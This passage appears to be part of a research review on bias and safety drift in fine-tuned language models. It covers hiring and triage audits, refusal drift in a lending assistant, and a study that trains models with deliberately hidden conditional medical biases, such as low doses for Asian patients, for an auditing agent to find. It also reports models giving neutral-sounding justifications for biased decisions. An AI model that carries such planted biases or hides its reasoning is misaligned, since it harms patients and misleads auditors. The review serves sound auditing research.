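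They compared LoRA with three other methods. IA³ learns numbers that strengthen or weaken signals inside the model. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning leave the model unchanged and learn a sequence of artificial inputs that goes before the user's text.

The fairness test used almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions on nine characteristics, including age, race and disability. In one example, a boy and a girl talk to their teacher after a maths class, and the question is who is bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown". A second version adds facts that answer the question. Accuracy on the ambiguous version shows how often the model avoids guessing, and a separate bias score shows how far its guesses follow stereotypes.

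| Base model | Accuracy on ambiguous questions before fine-tuning | Bias on ambiguous questions before fine-tuning | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.03 | No clear average change |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.11 | Lower accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | Lower accuracy on both, with the widest losses on ambiguous questions |
| Gemma-7B | 0.28 | 0.23 | Lower accuracy on both, but less bias on ambiguous questions |

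The starting scores helped identify the safest choice, since Qwen began with the best result on ambiguous questions and degraded least after adaptation. They were a poor guide to how much the other models would change. In a quarter of the models adapted from Llama, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by at least 30 points. A 30-point drop takes Llama from 0.57 to 0.27, about where Gemma began, so someone who picked Llama over Gemma for its better starting score could have lost the whole advantage.

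Gemma's lower bias score is not clearly an improvement, because its accuracy also fell. It was guessing more often, and its guesses followed stereotypes less consistently. A model that always picked the boy or the girl at random would have a bias score of zero but would never give the right answer.

IA³ was the least disruptive method, with no significant loss on any fairness measure. LoRA significantly reduced accuracy on ambiguous questions, while prompt-tuning and P-tuning reduced it on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. No method consistently reduced bias. The losses were largest on questions about sexual orientation and nationality, and tended to be greatest for the characteristics on which the base models had been fairest. Part of this may be because high scores have further to fall, but it is still a reason to test groups that the base model treated well.

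Small technical settings such as LoRA's rank, the number of columns in the added matrix B, can matter too. In a follow-up, Taraghi and colleagues varied the rank. Average accuracy on clear questions stayed the same with 4 columns but fell by 8 points with 16. Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by 6 or 7 points at every rank tested. The follow-up was too small to establish the differences between ranks statistically, but developers normally choose the rank based on cost and performance and may not think to retest fairness.

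Fine-tuning can change a model's bias even when the training data aren't about people. In a further 96 models, fine-tuned on programming exercises, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell significantly and bias on clear questions rose. So a developer who finds nothing objectionable in the training data still can't rule out a change in bias.

The main limit of this work for a hospital or a law firm is that none of the models were trained on medical, legal or financial text. It shows that ordinary fine-tuning can shift fairness scores, but not in which direction training on clinical notes would shift them. Finding that out requires testing medical models, for example with a counterfactual audit of their clinical decisions.

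### Bias that appears in a realistic prompt

A base model that looks fair in a simple test can turn out to be biased in use, even without further training. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave commercial and open-weight models job applications that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender, and asked whether to invite the candidate for an interview. Every prompt told the models to avoid bias. In the simple version of the test, which followed earlier studies, the models showed almost no bias.

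Adding details an employer would include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its public careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, led to differences of up to 12 per cent in interview rates in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Any bias that emerged favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so an auditor who tested only for discrimination against Black or female candidates would have missed it.

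The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, because it justified the biased decisions on neutral grounds. Removing names from the applications wasn't a complete solution. When Karvonen and Marks left race unstated but mentioned membership of an alumni network, the models' decisions still differed between applicants linked to historically Black universities, such as Howard, and those linked to mostly white ones, such as Georgetown. This part of the result is harder to interpret, because a university's name also conveys other information, such as prestige.

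Karvonen and Marks used short artificial examples to find the directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender. They then shifted that activity to a neutral midpoint while the models judged real résumés. The differences in interview rates fell to below 2.5 per cent in every case and usually below 1 per cent. So the models represented race and gender in much the same way in the simple examples and the real résumés, although the simple test had not indicated that this would affect their decisions. An employer can use this method only with access to a model's internal activity, which normally excludes closed commercial models.

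### Why the results differ

The studies used different models, changed different things between the first test and the second, and often changed the test as well.

| Study | Models | What changed between tests | Same measure each time? | Did the first score predict the second? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Fixed word embeddings | Embeddings became part of a trained system | No | Not reliably |
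| Steed and colleagues | One fill-in-the-blank model | Full fine-tuning as a classifier | No | Moderately, mostly because of the fine-tuning data |
| Kaneko and colleagues | 28 fill-in-the-blank models | Full fine-tuning for three tasks | No | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Lum and colleagues | Seven generative models | The task | Same formulas on different tasks | No better than chance |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Four generative models | The form of the question | Yes | Well for the pattern, less well for the size |
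| Taraghi and colleagues | Four generative models | Weights or learned inputs | Yes | Partly, depending on the model and method |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open generative models | Details in the prompt | Yes | No, since bias appeared where there had been almost none |

Differences in measurement explain part of the disagreement. If WEAT and a hiring test disagree, the bias may have changed, or the two may never have measured the same thing. Sivakumar and colleagues give this mismatch in measures as a possible reason for the earlier negative results. It can't explain all of the disagreement, because Taraghi and colleagues, and Karvonen and Marks, also kept their measures the same and found large changes.

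Lum and colleagues explain that "intrinsic" has also changed meaning. It once referred only to the geometry of embeddings. Later researchers applied it to the probabilities a model gives to sentences, and some now use it for any test run before fine-tuning. The same set of questions can therefore count as extrinsic in one paper and intrinsic in another, so the claim that intrinsic scores don't predict later bias is hard to assess without knowing which scores it refers to.

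The kind of adaptation seems to matter most. Turning a fill-in-the-blank model into a classifier teaches it a new task, and the new data can largely determine how it treats each group. Rephrasing a question changes neither the model nor the task, so most of the pattern unsurprisingly survives. LoRA falls between the two because it changes the model but keeps its general abilities. It would help to know whether a LoRA model stays most biased about the same groups as its base model even when its overall scores change. Taraghi and colleagues measured the changes in scores but did not report this correlation.

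### When a base-model score is enough

A base model's score is most informative when an organisation uses the model without further training, for a task similar to the one in the test. Even then, it is more useful for choosing which groups to check than for predicting how large a difference to expect. If a model strongly associates certain jobs with men, it makes sense for a recruiter to check those jobs first. A bad score is also more useful than a good one because it gives auditors a specific problem to look for. A good score may not hold when the prompt changes. The models in the hiring experiment had nearly perfect scores until the prompt named an employer.

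After any fine-tuning, the organisation needs to rerun the bias test on the adapted model, even if it used LoRA or the training data were unrelated to social groups. The old score is still useful as a baseline for measuring drift, as long as the questions, prompts and scoring stay the same.

Repeating the bias test used before adaptation is not enough if the model will do a different job afterwards. A hospital that uses a model to write discharge letters should compare letters for similar patients, using its real prompt and documents, because a multiple-choice test leaves out most of what could affect the result. It should repeat the comparison after any substantial change to the prompt.

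## Emergency triage: a bias audit of general, medical and fine-tuned models

Taraghi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations often lowered fairness scores, but training on clinical records might have a different effect. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general model to judge how urgently children in an emergency department need care. They then tested whether irrelevant facts about a child changed the model's answers. They ran the same test on the original model and eight others, including several medical models.

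### One added phrase at a time

American emergency departments commonly sort patients with the five-level Emergency Severity Index. Level 1 is for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, and level 2 is for others at high risk. Stable patients are assigned level 3 if they will probably need several resources, such as a scan and blood tests, level 4 if they will probably need one, and level 5 if they will probably need none. A patient rated less urgent than they are may wait too long, while one rated more urgent than they are may take a bed from somebody sicker.

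Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with QLoRA on about 117,000 visits to a children's hospital, each labelled with the triage level a nurse had chosen. For the audit, they used 352 other visits with unusually complete notes. Each model first chose a level from a short clinical description of the child. It then received the same description with one extra phrase, for example that the family needed an interpreter or had no insurance. The 39 phrases covered 18 characteristics, including race, housing and how crowded the department was, giving 13,728 comparisons per model. The researchers kept the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings the same, and instructed the models in the prompt to ignore such background facts.

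Some of the phrases could reasonably affect a nurse's decision. For instance, if an ambulance crew has phoned ahead, the child may be sicker than the notes indicate. Aljohani and colleagues therefore call every change "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for changes that follow from clinically irrelevant facts, such as race, language, insurance or housing.

To rule out random variation, they also ran every model five times on the unaltered cases. One MedGemma model gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4 per cent of cases, so they dropped it from the bias tests. The other nine models were almost perfectly consistent.

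### How to count a shift

The audit compares each model with itself:

shift = (level with the added phrase) − (level without it)

Level 1 is the most urgent, so a positive shift means that the phrase made the child seem less urgent. Aljohani and colleagues calculate six figures from the shifts:

- The any-shift rate is the share of comparisons in which the level changed at all.
- The undertriage rate is the share with a positive shift.
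- The overtriage rate is the share with a negative shift.
- The significant-shift rate is the share that moved by more than one level in either direction.
- The mean shift is the average of all the shifts, including the zeros.
- The mean absolute shift is the same average with the minus signs removed.

Here are four invented cases in which the added phrase is "uninsured":

| Case | Level without the phrase | Level with the phrase | Shift |
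|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle injury | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stomach pain | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Breathing difficulty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fever | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Two of the four levels changed, so the any-shift rate is 50 per cent. The undertriage, overtriage and significant-shift rates are each 25 per cent. The mean shift is (0 + 1 + 0 − 2) ÷ 4 = −0.25, and the mean absolute shift is (0 + 1 + 0 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0.75. Shifts in each direction need to be counted separately because they can cancel out in the mean. If the child with a fever had moved by only one level, the mean shift would have been zero even though half of the answers had changed.

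In this audit, "undertriage" means a level less urgent than the model's own earlier answer, whereas the term normally means a level less urgent than the patient needs. If the child with stomach pain really belonged at level 4, the irrelevant phrase would have corrected a mistake, and the audit would still count the change as undertriage.

### What fine-tuning changed

Aljohani and colleagues report an any-shift rate across all phrases of 16.02 per cent for the base Qwen model and 5.27 per cent for the fine-tuned version. But a simple average of their published rates for the 39 phrases gives 19.7 and 6.0 per cent, so the overall figures must use a different weighting or selection of tests. Fine-tuning cut the rate to about a third by either calculation.

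The results for race and language alone do match the detailed ones:

| Model | Type | Any shift (%) | Shift of more than one level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Adapted for triage | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | Medical | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | Medical | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General | 22.8 | 3.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | Medical | 40.5 | 29.7 |
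| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 52.8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 57.7 | 31.2 |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | Medical | 71.7 | 54.9 |

Neither size nor medical training reliably protected against bias. A phrase about race or language changed the triage rating from MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, one of the largest MedGemma models, by two or more levels in over half of the tests. On a second set of 245 cases based on the official triage handbook, the figure was 53.94 per cent.

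The fine-tuned model's low rate on the handbook cases is weaker evidence because its training data included 245 handbook cases, apparently the same ones. Aljohani and colleagues nevertheless present these cases as an external check. The 352 hospital cases are a better test of the fine-tuned model, although they come from the hospital that also supplied training data.

### Whom the shifts favour

The any-shift rate doesn't show whether a model treats one group worse than another. In the fine-tuned model, "White" changed 4.8 per cent of answers and "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 4.3 per cent. To find a difference between groups, an auditor has to compare the effects of the two phrases. For this comparison, the next table gives each phrase's undertriage rate minus its overtriage rate. A positive number means that the phrase made the model's answers less urgent on balance.

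| Pair of phrases | Base model (percentage points) | Fine-tuned model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| English / needs an interpreter | +9.4 / −8.2 | +2.8 / +2.0 |
| White / Black | +1.7 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +0.9 |
| Stable housing / unstable housing or homeless | +17.6 / −13.1 | +2.3 / −1.4 |
| Weekday daytime / busy night or weekend | +13.1 / −1.1 | +5.7 / +7.7 |

The base model rated children as more urgent if their families needed an interpreter and less urgent if their families spoke English, a gap of almost 18 points. Fine-tuning reduced this gap to about 1 point and the housing gap from 31 points to 4. The base model also changed many answers for both Black and white children, but the balance between higher and lower urgency was nearly the same for both groups. One case out of 352 is 0.3 points, so the small differences that remain after fine-tuning could easily be due to chance.

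A high any-shift rate can therefore mean that extra text of any kind easily changes a model's output. *The Medium is the Message* raises the same concern about clinical bias tests, and compares changes of gender with changes that should not matter, such as typing errors and extra spaces. The triage audit has no such comparison. Adding an irrelevant phrase such as "Form colour: blue" would have shown how much of each model's rate had nothing to do with the patient.

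Fine-tuning made the model worse in one respect. When the added phrase described a child arriving on a busy night or weekend, the base model chose a less urgent level in 7.1 per cent of cases, and the fine-tuned model in 10.5 per cent. The any-shift rate for that phrase still fell, from 15.3 to 13.4 per cent, because shifts towards greater urgency became much rarer. A hospital that looked only at the any-shift rate would have seen an improvement and missed the increased risk of these children being made to wait.

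Other models share the base model's tendency to rate homeless patients as more urgent. Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine commercial and open models in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the final version of their study used 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

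A homeless patient may benefit from seeing a doctor sooner, but more urgent care is not always better. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and an unprompted psychiatric referral can be insulting. Omar and colleagues could detect these differences because they asked about tests and treatment as well as priority. The triage audit records only a priority level from 1 to 5, so it would miss a model that gave two patients the same priority but recommended different care.

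### What a low rate leaves out

A model can have a low shift rate and still triage badly; for example, one that put every child at level 3 would have a shift rate of zero. On the handbook cases, MedLLaMA2 kept its answer in 97.2 per cent of the race and language tests, slightly more often than the fine-tuned Qwen model (96.5 per cent), so an auditor who ranked the models by stability alone could have recommended it. But Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, had already measured how often these models agreed with nurses on almost the same hospital cases. MedLLaMA2 disagreed with the nurse 82.9 per cent of the time, nearly always by choosing a more urgent level.

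The fine-tuned model did better on both measures. It disagreed with nurses in 25.9 per cent of cases, compared with 51.7 per cent for the base model. Aljohani and colleagues also checked that it had not simply learned to ignore added text, by inserting facts that should change the triage level and comparing how often each model moved to a more urgent one.

| Added clinical fact | Base model (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) |
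|---|---|---|
| The child is having a seizure | 85.8 | 100.0 |
| Severe breathing difficulty and low oxygen | 85.8 | 92.6 |
| Pain rated 10 out of 10 | 63.9 | 89.8 |
| Will probably need tests, imaging, fluids and medication | 35.8 | 39.5 |

So the fine-tuned model became less sensitive to irrelevant facts and more sensitive to relevant ones, which is what a hospital would want. But in 5.1 per cent of cases, adding the information that a child would need several resources wrongly led it to choose a less urgent level.

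Agreement with nurses is an imperfect standard because nurses make mistakes and may be biased. When paediatric emergency doctors reviewed 100 of the test cases, they agreed with the nurse's triage level in 74. In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and Doremus used a language model to study such decisions and changed the references to the patient's sex in triage notes. They found that women received less urgent ratings than men with identical conditions. The difference was larger when the nurse was a woman and smaller when the nurse had more experience. The audit by Aljohani and colleagues could not have found a bias like this because sex is not among its 18 characteristics.

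Adding a phrase for every characteristic would not solve the problem. Suppose nurses at a hospital had regularly underrated the pain of sickle-cell disease, which in the United States mostly affects Black people. A model trained on their decisions would learn to rate sickle-cell pain as less urgent. If an auditor then added "White" or "Black" to a sickle-cell case, the urgency rating might not change, and the model would pass the test even though its ratings still made Black patients wait. The hospital's records had no separate field for race or insurance, so any bias in the nurses' labels would have had to reach the model through symptoms and descriptions such as sickle-cell pain. Finding that bias requires comparing the model's ratings with what patients turned out to need, and Aljohani and colleagues are building a test set based on such outcomes.

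The comparison between models also depends on how each model's answer was obtained. In label scoring, a program calculates how likely the model is to give each of the five levels and picks the most likely, so there is always a valid answer. In text generation, the model writes a reply and the level is extracted from it. Aljohani and colleagues mention label scoring only when describing the fine-tuned model, and describe text generation for the audit in general. If they used different methods for the base and fine-tuned versions, part of the drop from 16.02 to 5.27 per cent may not be due to training. The extreme figures for MedGemma-27B-Text-IT also need checking for this reason. Its answers were identical in five repeated runs, which rules out random variation but not a consistent extraction error. Running every model with both methods would show how much the choice of method affects the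 results.

Finally, short labels such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured" may be too mild a test. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, added longer descriptions of patients' backgrounds to medical exam questions. An earlier test that changed one word had found that GPT-4o answered 4.2 percentage points more accurately for white patients than for Black ones. With the longer descriptions, the gap was 18.7 points. Xiao and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by trying each description on a smaller model and rewriting those that failed to change its answer, so the 18.7-point gap does not estimate the effect on ordinary patients.

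### Does medical training raise or lower bias?

The Qwen results show that adaptation can lower measured bias. MedGemma did badly, but its base model, Gemma 3, might have done just as badly. The audit didn't include Gemma 3, so it doesn't establish that adaptation made MedGemma more biased.

*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Ngo and colleagues extracted only social facts, such as occupation, marital status and smoking, from 958 patient notes from a French hospital and rewrote them to remove grammatical gender. Nine models then guessed each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for "uncertain". Ngo and colleagues treated distance from 4 as a sign of stereotyping.

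The three medically trained models showed bias in the same direction as general models of the same family, but slightly more of it. The fairest comparison is for HuatuoGPT, because the study also tested Qwen2.5-72B, the model it was built from. The other two, Med42 and OpenBioLLM, were built from Meta's Llama 3, while the general model in the study was the later Llama 3.3. On a sample of 100 patients, Med42 linked manual jobs with men more strongly than Llama 3.3 did, and OpenBioLLM did so less strongly. The change of Llama version can't explain why the two medical models differ from each other. The most likely cause is a difference in how their developers trained them, so a hospital can't predict how biased a model will be just from knowing that it is a medical one.

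Guessing a patient's gender is an artificial task, and a guess other than 4 can be justified, since most builders in France are men. The result matters more if the guess overrides the patient's record. Ngo and colleagues give an example in which a model suggested menstrual problems as a diagnosis for a patient recorded as male in his notes.

Rankings also change with the task. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), six models answered 150 medical exam questions with and without an opening sentence about the patient's race and sex. The sentence changed 20.3 per cent of answers overall. MedGemma 27B had the lowest rate, at 16.0 per cent, although the two MedGemma models of that size were among the worst in the triage audit. The exam test has its own flaw. The added sentence gave the patient's age as 45 whenever the question didn't open with an age, even if the question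 was about a newborn, so some changed answers may simply reflect confusion. Still, a hospital choosing a triage model would have learned little from MedGemma's good exam result.

### When another model does the judging

A triage level is a number, so anyone can check whether it has changed. Explanations are harder to score, and auditors often use another language model to do it. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for stereotypes in the models' explanations. It flagged 3,128 pieces of evidence, none of which a clinician checked, and put 1,932 of them in a catch-all category called "Other".

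*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such judgements depend on the evaluator. Three models answered questions from invented mental health patients, and Llama3-ChatQA, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 each evaluated every answer. The evaluators decided, for example, whether an answer advised the patient to see a doctor. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.118, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A common minimum for human reviewers is 0.6.

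Simple percentage agreement can hide this. Llama and OLMo agreed in 97.6 per cent of cases on whether an answer recommended tests or a specialist, but only because both nearly always answered no, and their kappa was 0.000.

In one comparison, two evaluators gave opposite results for the same answers. By OLMo's judgements, patients who gave few details were advised to see a doctor more often than patients who gave many, and by Qwen's, less often. Both differences were statistically significant, but a significance test estimates whether a result would hold for a different sample of questions. It can't detect an evaluator that makes the same kind of mistake every time. Liu and colleagues recommend using several evaluators and publishing how well they agree. Their evaluators were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Newer and larger ones may agree more often, but an auditor would need to check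 this against human judgements.

### Searching for a bias nobody has named

A counterfactual test can find only the biases that somebody thought to test. An alternative is to give a language model access to the adapted model and let it choose its own questions. To find out whether such an auditing agent works, researchers need models whose biases they already know. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, made some by planting biases on purpose. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it, much as biologists use fruit flies.)

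They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on invented medical questions to produce one of three biases:

- If the patient is a woman, choose rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis.
- If the patient is young, choose the most aggressive treatment.
- If the patient is Asian, choose the lowest dose or mildest drug.

Other training examples described patients outside the target group and kept the correct answer, to teach the model to apply the bias only to that group. Wang and colleagues accepted a model trained for age or race bias if it picked the biased answer in at least 60 per cent of questions about the target group and at most 30 per cent of other questions. For gender bias, the limits were 75 and 5 per cent. Of 603 trained versions, 163 met these criteria.

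The auditing agent, Gemma 4 31B, was told that the medical model might be biased, but not which bias to look for. It began with ten of the model's answers: three about patients from the target group, two about similar patients outside it, and five to general medical questions. Wang and colleagues chose the answers so that the three sets were about equally accurate. Otherwise, the agent could have found the bias just by looking at what the wrong answers had in common.

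The agent then had up to 15 turns to question the model. One of its tools let it write new multiple-choice cases, so it could describe the same illness in a man and a woman and compare the answers. At the end it declared the model biased or clean, or the result inconclusive, and described any bias in its own words. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared the description with the true one and graded it from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues audited each biased model three times, had each audit graded three times, and averaged the nine grades.

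They report these average grades instead of the share of biases found, so the study doesn't provide a success rate in the usual sense. The agent did best on the race bias, less well on gender and worst on age. The order matches how often the models mentioned the bias when asked to reason step by step:

| Planted bias | Biased answers whose reasoning mentioned the bias (%) | Agent's ranking |
|---|---|---|
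| Asian patients, low dose | 79 | Best |
| Women, rheumatoid arthritis | 44 | Middle |
| Young patients, aggressive treatment | 9 | Worst |

Across the 163 models, the correlation between these mentions and the agent's grade was 0.79. Much of the agent's success therefore came from biases that the models stated openly. One model chose a low dose for a 35-year-old man and wrote that his Asian origin might affect how he processed the drug. Natural biases may be less obvious. In the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, the models justified biased decisions on neutral grounds. That makes the age bias the most realistic of the three in this respect, and the agent was worst at finding it.

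Tools that show a model's internal activity gave mixed results. All three that Wang and colleagues tried helped the agent find the race bias. On the age bias, a method meant to make the model more honest lowered the average grade by 0.21 points. In one case, this method led the model to mention lithium, a drug that was not in the question. The agent suspected a bias towards prescribing lithium and, in one of the audits, spent its turns on that idea and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

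The experiment was also easier than a real audit. Every model was biased, so the study can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag an unbiased model. Half of the starting answers were about the target group or its comparison group, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for couldn't select examples this way. The questions came from medical exams with fixed answer options, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these may not capture the complexity of real clinical decisions.

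The planted biases probably differ from natural ones most in their strength. They determined most answers about the target group, while most phrases in the triage audit changed fewer than 10 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers. Comparing a pair of cases takes two turns, so an agent that used its whole budget could compare seven pairs. If a phrase changes 5 per cent of answers, the agent would see no change in any of the seven about 70 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 7), and it would need 59 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one changed answer. In practice, without the internal tools, it stopped after an average of 3.4 turns, not enough to compare two pairs. An agent may still be useful for suggesting characteristics the auditor had overlooked, such as sex in the triage audit, but measuring their effect would take hundreds of paired cases.

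## A lending assistant tested with general and lending-specific prompts

The triage audit used cases from the job the model was meant to do. A developer may instead rely on a general safety test, a list of harmful requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for instructions on making a weapon. Although refusal is neither bias nor hallucination, researchers have measured it before and after fine-tuning in many models, so those results are useful evidence of how well a general test can replace one written for a particular field.

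### The lending case

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe software for measuring and repairing the changes that fine-tuning causes. In one demonstration, they fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to make an assistant for assessing credit risk. They tested the model before and after fine-tuning with general harmful requests and with adversarial fair-lending prompts, which try to get the model to discriminate in ways that fair-lending rules forbid. For the lending prompts, they counted refusals and answers that used a protected trait, such as sex or religion, to justify a decision.

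| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality (higher is better) | 0.341 | 0.524 |
| Refusals of general harmful requests | 91.5% (87–95) | 87.5% (82–91) |
| Refusals of fair-lending prompts | 8.3% (2–26) | 0% (0–14) |
| Answers citing a protected trait | 66.7% (47–82) | 95.8% (80–99) |

A bank that looked only at the first two rows would conclude that the model had become much better at its job and only slightly less safe.

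The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent Wilson confidence intervals, assuming 200 general prompts and 24 lending prompts. Seth and colleagues don't report either number for this case, but these are the smallest numbers consistent with all the percentages they publish. Forty-eight lending prompts would also fit, but only if every count were even.

Refusals on the 24 lending prompts fell from two to none. Seth and colleagues call this "a collapse to no refusals", but a change of two prompts could easily be chance. Even a fall from four to none on 48 prompts would not be clear evidence of a real change.

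The rise in answers citing a protected trait, from 16 to 23, is harder to attribute to chance. Only one answer cited no protected trait after fine-tuning, so if both models received the same prompts, at most one answer could have improved. That means either seven answers got worse and none improved, or eight got worse and one improved. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 1.6 per cent of the time in the first case and 3.9 per cent in the second, both below the usual 5 per cent threshold. The size of the increase is much less certain, ranging from about 7 to 49 percentage points if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples.

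Refusals on the general test fell from 183 to 175, but the published figures don't show whether this net drop is distinguishable from chance. It would be if no more than two requests changed from answered to refused, but Seth and colleagues don't report how many did.

### Drift and absolute level

The model was already failing the lending test before fine-tuning. It refused only two of the 24 lending prompts and cited a protected trait in 16 answers, even though it refused more than 90% of general harmful requests. The general test therefore did not reveal the original problem or most of the change after fine-tuning.

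An audit therefore has to report both the drift and the absolute level. The 8.3-point drop in lending refusals sounds moderate unless readers know that the rate couldn't have fallen any further. Reporting only the final level, 23 answers out of 24, would make fine-tuning look responsible for a fault that was mostly there already. With both figures, a bank could see that going back to the original model wouldn't solve its problem.

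Seth and colleagues don't name the original model, publish the lending prompts, or explain what the quality score measures or how they identified justifications based on a protected trait. If they simply searched for words such as "religion", they would also have counted answers that mentioned religion only to rule it out. Their employer, Lexsi Labs, sells commercial licences for the software, so it has some interest in examples where standard tests miss a fault.

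Even if every answer was scored correctly, the 95.8 per cent rate applies to prompts designed to provoke bad answers, not to ordinary loan applications. It also doesn't show that the assistant would decide differently for a man and a woman with the same finances, which would take a counterfactual test. After Seth and colleagues applied two repair methods, the model refused 97.5 per cent of general requests, more than the original model had. But it still cited protected traits in 20 of 24 lending answers, compared with 16 for the original.

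### How well general tests detect drift

Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned four general models on up to five kinds of harmless data, for 16 combinations in all. They averaged each model's refusal rate over seven general tests, and the table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Maths | Programming | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
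| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and training data, but how much they fell depended on both. Fine-tuning on the same programming exercises barely changed Qwen's refusals but removed most of the smaller Llama's. The smaller Llama lost more refusals than the larger one after training on legal text and fewer after medical text, so a bank couldn't estimate the drift in its own model from someone else's result.

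The 16 models confirm that general tests often pick up large changes, but none of them was trained on loan decisions or given lending prompts, so they can't confirm that general tests usually miss lending faults. In a separate medical case, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusals on HarmBench, a widely used general test, fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent, while its score on medical exam questions fell by only 1.9 points. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that training on 5,000 customer-service messages about bookings reduced strong refusals on another general test from an average of 42.6 per cent to single digits. A large drop on a general test is a good reason to investigate, but the small drop in the lending case didn't mean that the assistant was free of lending faults.

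General tests also give different results for the same model. After medical fine-tuning, the larger Llama scored 0.795 on HarmBench and 0.221 on AdvBench, another list of harmful requests. The two tests contain 400 and 520 requests respectively, too many for sampling error to explain the gap. The average over all seven tests was 0.565, far from both scores.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. For HarmBench, Seth and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether an answer is harmful. For AdvBench, they checked whether the answer opened with a standard refusal phrase, so a model that had learned to refuse in a doctor's words could have been scored as failing to refuse. The requests also differ between the benchmarks, and running both scorers on the same answers would separate the effect of the scoring from that of the requests.

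In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement in a larger study of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal models and versions they had fine-tuned themselves. Models frequently improved on some safety tests and got worse on others, whether the tests were general or written for the field. An organisation that ran only one test could report an improvement or a decline depending on which test it chose.

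Tests written for medicine have found declines in models adapted from Qwen3. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a safety test that uses medical conversations in Japanese, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 5.60 and a medical model built from it scored 4.50. For the 32-billion-parameter pair, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that another medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six measures, including fairness between demographic groups. The fairness result concerns bias directly, whereas most of this research measures refusals.

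Domain training doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with their base models and found no significant overall benefit from medical training. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

### When the same training gives different results

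An organisation that fine-tunes a model twice on the same data can get two different safety scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on general questions and answers with no safety content. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the order of the examples. They then gave 150 saved versions of the models the same 440 unsafe requests.

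Training on human-written answers made the models comply with more unsafe requests in every case, but the size of the increase varied. At one stage of training, Llama complied with 73 per cent of requests under one seed and 82 per cent under another. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results, because the models chose their words partly at random, and the results generally varied more after fine-tuning.

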